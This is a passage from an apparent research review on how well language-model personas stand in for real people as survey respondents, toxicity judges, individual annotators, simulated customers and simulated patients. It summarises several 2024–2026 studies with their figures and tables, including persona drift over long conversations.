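A persona panel doesn't need to match individuals if the developer only wants to know how opinions vary in a group. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested whether models could at least reproduce a group's answers. They used a Lithuanian survey in which 263 employees answered 68 questions about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees, each with eleven facts such as age, education and managerial role.

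They combined five comparisons into a score from 0 to 1. The comparisons cover how often people choose each answer, which answers go together, how consistent people are across related questions, how attitudes relate to performance, and how demographic groups differ. The score doesn't measure whether each persona matches the employee it simulates. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89 when compared with the full sample, so even a perfect simulation would not have reached 1.

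The best language model scored 0.81, and a Gaussian copula, a plain statistical model, scored 0.82. The copula records how often people choose each answer and which answers tend to go together, then generates invented respondents with the same patterns. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted it only to the other 163 employees, not to the people it was simulating. Unlike the language models, it needed those 163 completed questionnaires, but its result shows that a score of about 0.8 doesn't require any understanding of people or work.

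The language models' answers were too similar to one another. For the median model, the spread on a question was 55 percent of the human spread for work performance and 47 percent for engagement. The models also made people too consistent, so an employee with a positive attitude in one area tended to have one in every area. Park and colleagues found the same fault when models simulated Americans' attitudes. In their demographic personas, the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.57, compared with 0.26 in real people. With the richest personas, it was 0.38. A panel of simulated churchgoing mothers with this fault would contain too few women who attend every Sunday and still want their sons to have the lessons.

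The models were better at predicting the direction of group differences. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched only a persona's role between manager and non-manager, answers moved by 0.49 standard deviations on average, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. Changing only the persona's gender moved answers by 0.06, and the real data showed no clear gender difference. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore consider personas suitable for a pilot study that needs only the direction of an effect, but not for replacing a human sample.

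When the researchers ran the same 30 personas 20 times, 23 of the 31 models also gave answers at least as consistent as a published benchmark for people. As with the Rochester actors, this consistency did not make the answers valid. A simple classifier could tell every model's simulated respondents from real ones almost perfectly.

Averaging the answers of all 37 models for each persona produced a score of 0.56, worse than any single model's. Averaging removed much of the variation between personas, and it probably left the errors that the models shared. The models resembled each other about as closely as a typical one resembled the employees, with an average score of 0.73 between models and a median of 0.71 between models and employees. If five models agree that the mother would accept the chatbot's reply, a developer has much less evidence than if five mothers had said so.

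## Language models judging offensive and harmful text for other people

Most of the survey questions in the last section were about people's own attitudes or about policy, but a developer evaluating a chatbot's reply needs people's judgments of a particular text. Three studies from 2026 tested language models on such judgments, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a model estimated women's reactions to online comments about as well as a small sample of women did. In another, telling models to judge as a Black woman made them match Black women's judgments less well. In the third, models imitated individual annotators better after seeing some of their earlier judgments, but on average they did not clearly do better than always guessing each annotator's most frequent answer.

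The researchers asked the models for different things. A developer can ask a model to estimate a group's view ("What percentage of evangelical mothers would find this reply disrespectful?"), to act as a member of the group ("You are an evangelical mother. How disrespectful do you find this reply?"), or to imitate one person ("Here are eight replies that Ruth has judged. Which of these two would she prefer?"). A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

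### Estimating how many people object

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They used 120 online comments from an earlier study, in which about 55 American women and 54 men had rated each comment for themselves. Amin and colleagues added ratings from about 15 non-binary people per comment. The correct answer was the share of the group that had rated the comment "toxic" or "very toxic". Other participants estimated the same percentages, so the researchers could compare the models' estimates with people's.

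They measured mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between an estimate and the right answer. If *k* people or model runs each give an estimate and the researcher averages them, the error is:

*b*² + *cV* + (1 − *c*)*V*/*k*

Here *b* is the bias, or how far off the estimates are on average, *V* is the variance, or how widely single estimates scatter, and *c* is the correlation between different estimators' errors. Collecting more estimates shrinks only the last term.

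Suppose ten men estimate what share of women would find a comment toxic. On average they guess 10 percentage points too low, their guesses have a standard deviation of 20 points, and their errors correlate at 0.25 because they have picked up similar ideas about women. Written as fractions, *b*² is 0.01 and *V* is 0.04. One man's guess has a mean squared error of 0.05, so it is typically off by about 22 points. The average of all ten guesses has a mean squared error of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.023, so it is typically off by about 15 points. With a thousand such men, the average would still be off by about 14 points.

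A model's estimates vary much less. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, *V* was only about 0.001 but the average bias was about 10 points, so asking it again would hardly reduce the error. A model can therefore be reliable but not valid, as the Rochester actors were.

A woman who rates a comment for herself can't be wrong about her own view, but her answer is a rough estimate of what women in general think, because it counts as either 0 or 100 percent. If 60 percent of women find the comment toxic, the variance of one answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the average of *k* women's answers has a mean squared error of 0.24/*k*. A model that always said 40 percent would be wrong by 20 points every time, which gives a mean squared error of 0.04, the same as asking six women.

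This explains how Amin and colleagues could find that a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. The result is impressive for something that costs almost nothing, but an average of so few ratings is imprecise. When women are evenly split on a comment, the average of four women's answers is typically off by 25 points, and reducing that error to 10 points takes about 25 women. A developer who can recruit a few dozen people from the group can therefore expect a more accurate estimate from them than from these models.

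On the same estimating task, a single estimate from any of the three GPT models in the main comparison was also more accurate than a single person's, for all three groups. People tended to underestimate how many would object, and they were worse at predicting the reactions of a group they did not belong to, most clearly when women predicted men's reactions.

Amin and colleagues suggest that two errors reinforce each other in such cases. A man who estimates women's reactions may know few women who mind such comments, and he may also judge the comments by his own higher threshold. If each error lowers his estimate by 10 points, he is off by 20 points, and the squared error is four times that of a single 10-point mistake. They expect a model's errors to be less closely linked, because gaps in its knowledge and faults in how it answers come from different stages of training. The model they compared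 with people was similarly accurate for men and women, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### When reasoning makes the estimate worse

Reasoning step by step before answering made some of the models' estimates much worse. For example, Qwen3 32B reasoned that a comment calling all men trash did not target non-binary people, and estimated that 42 percent of them would find it toxic, when 89 percent actually did.

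Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift. The model was supposed to estimate how many people would object to a comment, but its reasoning shifted to whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. For ratings by non-binary people, this tended to lower the estimates, so the effect on accuracy depended on what a model had estimated without reasoning. Non-binary raters called the average comment toxic 63 percent of the time. Qwen3 8B had estimated 79 percent without reasoning, so a lower estimate was an improvement. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano had estimated 61 and 59 percent, and reasoning made them less accurate. The loss of accuracy was measured, but the explanation rests on a preliminary reading of the models' reasoning.

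Adding definitions of toxicity and of the rating levels to the prompt generally made the open GPT models more accurate, but adding three example comments with their correct percentages made GPT-5.1 less accurate. Averaging the answers of large models from different companies reduced the error modestly, although the best single model was often more accurate than the average.

### Smaller groups and differences between groups

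Amin and colleagues also used DICES, a set of 350 conversations with a chatbot, each with more than 100 safety ratings from people of varied backgrounds. In one conversation, a parent says they are going to hit their 14-year-old son with a belt for sneaking out and taking the car. The chatbot answers that it is "not picking up on your vibe, human". The models had to estimate what percentage of a group, such as college graduates, would call that answer unsafe.

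All 16 models became less accurate as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for less common groups, such as Black raters compared with white ones. Some of this may be an artefact of narrower groups having fewer raters, which makes their true percentages less certain. But several models did better with young men who had no more than a high-school education than with young people in general.

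A model could get a fairly low error by giving the same estimate for every group, just as predicting the item mean for everyone can look accurate, so a low error doesn't show that the model can tell groups apart. Amin and colleagues therefore subtracted one group's percentage from another's for each comment and checked whether the models predicted the difference.

| Who made the estimates | Women compared with men | Men compared with non-binary people |
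|---|---|---|
| People estimating for their own group | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The figures are correlations between the predicted and actual differences. For the difference between women and men, no model did significantly better or worse than people estimating for their own group, and GPT-5.1 reached 0.34 with moderate reasoning effort. For the difference between men and non-binary people, all three models in the table did significantly worse than people. Even people's correlations were low, partly because a dozen or so non-binary ratings per comment give only a rough idea of the true difference. But the same noise affected people and models, so it can't explain why people did better.

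Amin and colleagues expect people to remain better judges for small, close-knit groups and for groups that rarely appear in training data. They also warn against extending the result to political, moral or cultural questions without new tests. They accept that when a decision needs the consent or participation of those affected, letting stakeholders judge for themselves may matter more than statistical accuracy. All of these reservations could easily apply to a panel of evangelical mothers judging advice about sex education.

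### Telling a model to judge as a member

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested prompts closer to the usual persona prompt. They had 23 open models rate how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were, each on a five-point scale. They ran each model without a profile and then with one, using lines such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White." The human ratings came from 971 annotators and covered 7,210 texts.

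The researchers compared the spread of ratings as well as the average. Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a comment that hoped courts would strike down laws restricting what women can do with their bodies. The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but one woman found the comment very offensive and none of the men did.

Occhipinti and colleagues therefore used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far ratings have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one set into the other. To turn the men's ratings into the women's, both 2s move down one point and one 3 moves up two points. That is four points of movement across four people, so the distance is 1. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4, so they divided by 4 and subtracted the result from 1. This gives the men and women a match of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75,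 where 1 would be perfect.

The next table applies this to Llama 70B's answers. The researchers used the probability the model gave to each rating, so a single run produces a distribution of ratings.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Match with the men | Match with the women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
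| Llama, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 3.5 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 2.5 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Llama as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With the woman's profile, the model was almost certain that the comment was inoffensive. It matched the women slightly better than it had without a profile, but not as well as it did when it answered as a man. This example shows that a persona can lead a model to represent a divided group as nearly unanimous, though one comment with eight raters can't show how models behave in general.

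### Whose judgments the models matched

Without a profile, most models matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones. For instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, the average gap between white and Black annotators was 0.047. Whether annotators were men or women made almost no difference. Across the three tasks combined, every model was closest to college-educated annotators.

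Some of these gaps arose because some groups had more raters per text, which gives a wider spread of ratings that is easier to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, but every instruction-tuned model still matched white annotators better than the others. The pattern for education was less stable. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less. A developer who runs a model without a persona therefore can't assume that it represents the average person, or that it always matches the same group best.

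Adding a profile, which was supposed to correct this, made almost no difference on average for the instruction-tuned models, because gains for some groups cancelled out losses for others. The match between the models' ratings and the annotators' improved for white annotators and for men, but worsened for women and for Asian and Black annotators. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where the match fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.087 means the model's ratings moved about a third of a point further from Black women's ratings on the five-point scale. On politeness, the profiles did not worsen the match for any minority group.

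The profiles also moved the ratings by the wrong amount. The table converts the results for offensiveness to points on the five-point scale.

| Profile | How far the group's ratings were from the overall average | How far the profile moved instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Man | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Woman | +0.01 | +0.16 |
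| Black woman | +0.24 | +0.42 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than annotators did on average, but models given a Black person's profile exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet models given a woman's profile rated the comments as noticeably more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile triggers a stereotype of the group.

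This evidence is more convincing than the falling match scores. When the instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings rose, they tended to move further from the human ratings. If a model already rates comments as too offensive, even a correct upward shift for Black annotators will lower its match with them. On politeness, the models started well below the human average, so raising their ratings improved the match, even though only 5 of 11 profiles moved them in the direction the group actually differed. A developer could easily mistake this general correction for an understanding of the group.

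### Evidence that instruction tuning is responsible

Eleven of the models were available in versions from before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, adding a profile improved the average match for every group and for 10 of the 11 models. After tuning, it improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. Larger models matched people better overall, but profiles helped them no more than they helped smaller models.

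The untuned models spread their probability widely over the five ratings, and a prediction that spread out overlaps with almost any group's ratings. To test whether this explained the models' gain from a profile, Occhipinti and colleagues looked only at whether a model's most likely rating was also the group's most common one. On this measure, the untuned models' average gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032, so the spread didn't explain it.

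Amin and colleagues found a compatible pattern when they compared models before and after this later training. The trained models' estimates of women's reactions varied much less, with 16 to 33 times less variance in two of the pairs, but their average bias was larger. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the bias rose from about 1 point to about 10. Training a model to be a cautious assistant may well lead to rigid estimates of what offends people.

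Neither comparison shows which part of the training is responsible, and switching to an untuned model would be a poor fix. Without a profile, the tuned models in Occhipinti's study were 0.077 closer to the annotators than the untuned models, which gained far less than that from being given a profile. When the researchers changed the prompt so that the model stated its profile in the first person, as if in an interview, the tuned models did worse for all 16 groups.

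### Sounding like an outsider

Models likely learn such stereotypes from their training text. People rarely mention their race or disability when they write about something else, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone who can see. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether personas therefore resemble outsiders' ideas of a group more than the group itself. The study recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities. Some people answered questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023 gave free-text answers to the same questions.

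For some groups, the personas were closer to outsiders' imitations than to what group members wrote. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. A real person with impaired vision is much more likely to talk about immigration. Wang and colleagues compared the texts in six ways for each of the four models. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the persona was significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. The result for white people may arise because they seldom mention being white, so other people write much of the text that mentions it.

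Prompts that gave a Black persona a name, such as Darnell Pierre, often produced answers closer to those of Black participants than prompts that used the words "Black man", probably because people's names appear next to text they wrote themselves. Using names can't help with a disability or a religion that a name doesn't reveal.

The models also understated the variety within each group. Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers for each identity and sorted them into five positions. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three of the five, and all four models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. For example, the non-binary personas kept describing how others ignored their pronouns, while one real participant wrote that his situation was "a bit complicated" and that he used both "he" and "they".

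Training also explains this, because it rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, and minority views are by definition less likely. Making the output more random did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) also found much less variety in personas' answers than in real opinions, for many groups and social issues.

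Wang and colleagues seem to disagree with Occhipinti and colleagues on one point. They found no such misportrayal when personas judged whether a message was toxic, so they consider this use less harmful. But they tested this on only three messages, and the personas hardly differed in their judgments. Occhipinti and colleagues used 1,500 comments and newer models, so their evidence of harm should count for more.

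### Imitating one annotator

The studies so far concern groups. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate individuals on a task close to a value evaluation. They took conversations from a public dataset that Anthropic had built to train helpful and harmless assistants. Each conversation came with two possible replies, and 32 professional annotators chose the more helpful or the more harmless one, or said that neither was better. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained their reasons aloud.

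Each of the two criteria had 21 annotators, who each judged 100 pairs of replies. The researchers set aside 60 of each annotator's pairs for testing. They showed the model one, two, four or eight examples from the other 40, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons and sometimes with a record of the annotator's clicks and scrolling. The model then predicted the annotator's choices on the test pairs.

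Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given eight examples and reasons, had the best results on harmlessness. It predicted 58.1 percent of the choices correctly, compared with 48.2 percent without examples. On helpfulness, its accuracy rose from 50.0 to 55.8 percent with the same set-up. Random guessing would get 33 percent right.

The reasons were the most useful addition, and the records of clicks and scrolling often made predictions worse. But the reasons took about five minutes per pair to collect, while a judgment took less than one, so providing eight examples with reasons would take each person about three quarters of an hour.

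The examples contained information about the individual annotator. Averaged over all set-ups, a model that saw the annotator's own examples was more accurate than one that saw another annotator's, by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. The advantage was larger on both criteria with four or eight examples, and it disappeared on harmlessness with only one.

But a much simpler method did about as well. The next table covers the pairs on which at least two of the three annotators agreed.

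| How the annotator's choice was predicted | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The most frequent answer of all annotators | 45.1% | 34.3% |
| The annotator's own most frequent answer | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| Language model with the annotator's examples, average of all set-ups | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| The majority choice for that pair | 79.8% | 76.7% |

If an annotator often says that neither reply is better, predicting "neither" every time gets many answers right without reading any replies. On average, the models did not significantly beat this method on either criterion. That average covers 64 combinations of model and examples, including bad ones, so it understates how well the best set-up did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons beat the method by about 8 or 9 points. But He and colleagues report no significance test for that lead, and luck probably explains part of it,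 since it is the best of 64 results.

The bottom row also overstates how well the majority predicts an annotator's choice, because the majority includes that annotator's own vote. Even so, the gap of 24 to 31 points suggests that a few other annotators' opinions of the same two replies could predict that choice far better than the model did.

Much of the models' difficulty came from neutral answers. Annotators saw no difference in harmlessness in 44 percent of the pairs and no difference in helpfulness in 31 percent. The models gave neutral answers at most 4 percent of the time without examples, and only 10 to 20 percent with them. A developer who uses such personas to compare two drafts could see a clear preference where many real people have none.

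Annotators who often disagreed with their colleagues were harder to imitate on both criteria. When an annotator went against the majority, the models predicted the annotator's choice about 36 percent of the time. He and colleagues point out that random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time in these cases, and predicting the majority's choice would always be wrong. The predictions still contained some information about individual annotators, since the models departed from the majority more often when the annotator did. That information is too weak to reliably identify people who object to a reply that most others like.

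All four models in the study were already old when it appeared, so current ones may do better. The annotators also did not judge the same pairs twice. Without a retest ceiling, nobody can tell how close 58 percent is to the best possible score.

### Asking the same model both ways

These studies differ in more than the question they asked the models. Amin and colleagues also used some stronger models than Occhipinti and colleagues did, and compared estimates with dozens of raters per comment instead of a few. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, make a cleaner comparison, but with survey questions instead of offensive text. They gave three open models questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. Each model stated what percentage of a country's people would choose each answer, and also answered the questions as a typical member of that country.

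On the kind of matching score Occhipinti and colleagues used, the stated percentages scored between 0.84 and 0.88, and answers given as a member scored between 0.77 and 0.80. The two methods were about equally good at finding a country's most common answer. The stated percentages scored higher because they had a more realistic spread, while a model acting as a member put most of its probability on one or two answers. For 37 percent of questions, the answer a model rated most common in the country differed from the one it was most likely to give as a member.

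The advantage of estimating is probably smaller than the scores suggest, because cautious guesses can score well without any knowledge of the country. When Liu and colleagues asked one model for percentages without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to its answers among the 66 countries. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly, as the model's were.

The difference between estimating and acting also helps explain why earlier research on simulated opinions looks mixed. A literature table in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) lists Argyle's study of American voters as a success and Wang's study as a failure. Wang and colleagues say their conclusion differs from that of more positive studies because they chose questions on which groups differ, looked at individual answers instead of averages, and let people answer in their own words.

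Suppose that 60 percent of evangelical mothers would accept the chatbot's advice about the sex education lessons, and that a model has learned this. If the developer asks for a percentage, the model can output 60. If the developer instead runs a persona of such a mother 100 times, the model may produce the most likely answer every time, so that all 100 personas accept the advice. The developer would then conclude that none of these mothers would object, when 40 percent would.

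## Language models playing users in conversation

In the studies discussed so far, language models answered survey questions or judged texts that someone else had written. A simulated user has to keep up a conversation, and each message it sends can change what the tested model does next. In three studies from 2026, people and language models played the same users in conversations with the same AI systems. The systems usually did better with simulated users than with people, and the simulated users poorly predicted which tasks people would find difficult.

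### The same shop with different customers

τ-Bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents, which are language models that can take actions as well as talk. Each of its 115 retail tasks gives a simulated user a customer's instructions, for example to return part of an order. The agent can search and change the shop's database and has to follow the shop's policies. It passes if the database ends up exactly as the task specifies and its messages contain all the information the customer was supposed to get. Software checks both conditions.

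In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed the model playing the customer while keeping GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o passed 67.0 percent of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5, and 67.8 and 71.3 percent with two other models. Each figure averages only three runs, so the 9-point gap between the two Sonnet models is imprecise, and Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training. Still, a developer who tested two agents with different simulated customers could easily mistake a difference between the customers for one between the agents.

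The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers in 18 of the tasks. GPT-4o had attempted each task five times with another copy of GPT-4o as the customer, and the researchers chose three tasks for each possible number of passes, from zero to five. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50 percent. With American participants, it was 45.2 percent.

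Those averages look close only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the three tasks that the agent had never passed with a simulated customer, it passed 30.8 percent of the time with Americans. On the three tasks that it had passed 60 percent of the time with simulated customers, it passed 39.0 percent of the time with Americans. Across the six levels of difficulty, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points.

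Luck probably explains part of the result on the hardest tasks. An agent that passes a task a quarter of the time has a 24 percent chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. Luck is less likely to explain the result on the moderate tasks, because more simulated runs would probably have moved their success rate towards the benchmark's average of about 68 percent, which is further from the human result.

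### Whom the simulated customer resembled

Seshadri and colleagues did not give the simulated customers a nationality or dialect, so they compared every group of people with the same simulated results. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated customers |
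|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The agent was less successful with speakers of African American English, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, its success rate was 33.4 percent with these speakers and 52.1 percent with the other American group, though the lower figure comes from only 22 people. Because race and dialect went together in this sample, the study can't show how much of the gap came from the way people wrote.

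The differences between the smaller groups are less certain. Forty people doing four tasks each produce only about 27 conversations per level of difficulty. By a rough calculation, even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of about 5 points with so few conversations, because chance differences in either direction count as gaps. Success rates also did not differ significantly between countries. The poor fit for Indian participants is therefore weaker evidence than the contrast between the two American dialects, which is based on over a hundred people in one group and about a hundred in the other.

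Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 49 percent of the failures and the customer alone in 40 percent. With people, the figures were about 24 and 62 percent. People were ambiguous, misunderstood things or followed only some of their instructions. A developer who read only the failures with simulated customers would work on the agent's errors and might never notice how badly it copes with a confused customer.

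However, the participants were also playing a role. They had no parcel to send back and worked from written instructions, like standardized patients with no training. Some of their mistakes may have come from skimming the instructions, and a customer who wants her own money back is less likely to make those mistakes. The study therefore shows how language models differ from people playing the same role, and real customers might differ from both.

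### Polite, patient and well informed

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the whole benchmark with people, including its 50 airline tasks. They recruited 451 participants and compared them with 31 language models playing the customer. The agent, this time GPT-5.2, passed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest pass rate with them was 77.8 percent.

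The simulated customers were more cooperative than people and more alike. The table compares people with GPT-4o as the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switched to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the agent made a mistake, people were more accusatory than any of the 31 models. A person might complain that the agent had already asked that question, while a simulated customer would offer an email address without complaining. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number in their first message, where a person might say only that she needed help with a return. When the agent gets all the details up front, the conversation doesn't test whether it can ask for missing information.

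Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". This could plausibly explain the agent's higher success rate, but they did not test it by changing one behaviour at a time. Seshadri and colleagues provide some more direct evidence. When they told simulated customers to be less polite, the pattern of successes changed and the gap narrowed for some of the groups the simulation had fitted worst.

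Zhou and colleagues compared the models using an index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores for communication style, information given, clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate and ratings of the conversation. For each behaviour, they doubled the smaller of the two rates and divided the result by the sum of the two rates. On politeness, GPT-4o would get 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or 48 out of 100.

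One group of people scored 92.9 on the index when compared with another, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3, and the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9. Four models specially trained to imitate people scored between 46.5 and 66.9. The behaviour scores are lenient in one respect, because they compare only averages. A model would get full marks for politeness if every customer it simulated were polite in exactly 15.3 percent of messages, even though some real customers are always polite and others never are.

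### Generous ratings

The participants also rated the agent after each conversation, and the language models rated the same conversations, which tests the rating role separately. GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average for the models, rated the agent as more human-like than people did by 55 percent of the scale. Its overall rating was higher than theirs by 18 percent of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people only about whether the agent had completed the task.

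The Rochester actors erred in the other direction, rating doctors lower than patients did, so stand-ins don't have a standard bias that a developer could subtract. If a language model both plays the user and rates the agent, its errors can add up, because it makes the conversation easier than a person would and then rates it generously.

The benchmark's automatic check did not match people's judgments either. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may still be right in these cases, since a customer can't see the database and may not know that the agent has cancelled the wrong order. But the customer does know whether the conversation was acceptable to her, which is what a value evaluation measures.

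### Patients with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users failed to predict how well people would do with a chatbot's medical advice. The study gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios describing symptoms they might have at home. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

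When the researchers gave the three models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2 percent of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition.

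The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They gave it a prompt that began "You are a patient. You do not have any medical knowledge" and instructed it to use everyday language and keep its messages short. It had ten conversations with each chatbot about each of the ten scenarios, 300 in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3 percent of the time. A developer who relied on them would have greatly overestimated how much the chatbots helped people.

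The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. The panel of religious parents in the first section also varied too little, but here the averages were wrong as well.

An overly optimistic simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hardest for people. The simulation showed this only weakly for choosing what to do. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, people using GPT-4o scored about 3 points higher. The figures were about 3 points for Llama 3 and 2 for Command R+, and only the first was clearly above zero.

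These slopes partly reflect the all-or-nothing results. If the simulated score rises from 0 to 100 between two scenarios while the human score rises from 20 to 70, the slope is only 0.5, even though the simulation put the scenarios in the right order. But that can't explain the slopes for naming conditions, which were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. These estimates are imprecise because there were ten scenarios per chatbot, but they give no sign that the simulation could predict where people would struggle.

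Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the chatbot needed, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant seemed to hold information back to test the chatbot. Many people also failed to use good advice. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of all the conversations, about twice as often as the participants named one in their final answers.

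A simulated user therefore has to imitate what people do with a reply as well as what they type. For example, the churchgoing mother's persona might read all of the chatbot's advice when the real mother would stop at the first sentence that annoyed her.

Bean's participants were not ill, so they lacked the fear and urgency of real patients, and the study used chatbots from 2024. Newer chatbots may be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out, which would change how well people do with them but would not make simulated patients respond like real people.

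### Drift within a conversation

A simulated user can also start out in character and gradually stop acting like the persona. One hypothesis is that the persona description, which normally comes at the beginning of the text the model processes, has less influence as the conversation grows. Training may also contribute, because developers train models to be agreeable, which makes it harder for them to stay in character as a disagreeable persona.

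Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested whether reminders could prevent this drift. They had four language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four language models rated those messages for 18 symptoms of ADHD, each on a scale from 0 to 3, giving a total between 0 and 54. The raters could not see the persona description.

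The researchers compared three kinds of reminder. The first was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona. The second repeated the whole persona description. For the third, a separate model identified symptoms that had become too weak or too strong and wrote instructions to correct them. Some reminders came after messages 8, 16 and 24, and others came only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value.

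| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific corrections | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without reminders, the symptoms had largely disappeared by the end. Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The last column covers only the period from the eighth message, when reminders could start working, which is why the score still fell by almost 8 points with specific corrections.

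Reminding the model of its persona only when it showed signs of drift had no clear overall advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. It also typically took more reminders of the first two kinds, four or five compared with three. Repeating the whole description worked somewhat better than the two sentences. A developer simulating a long conversation could therefore repeat the persona every few messages instead of building a system to detect drift.

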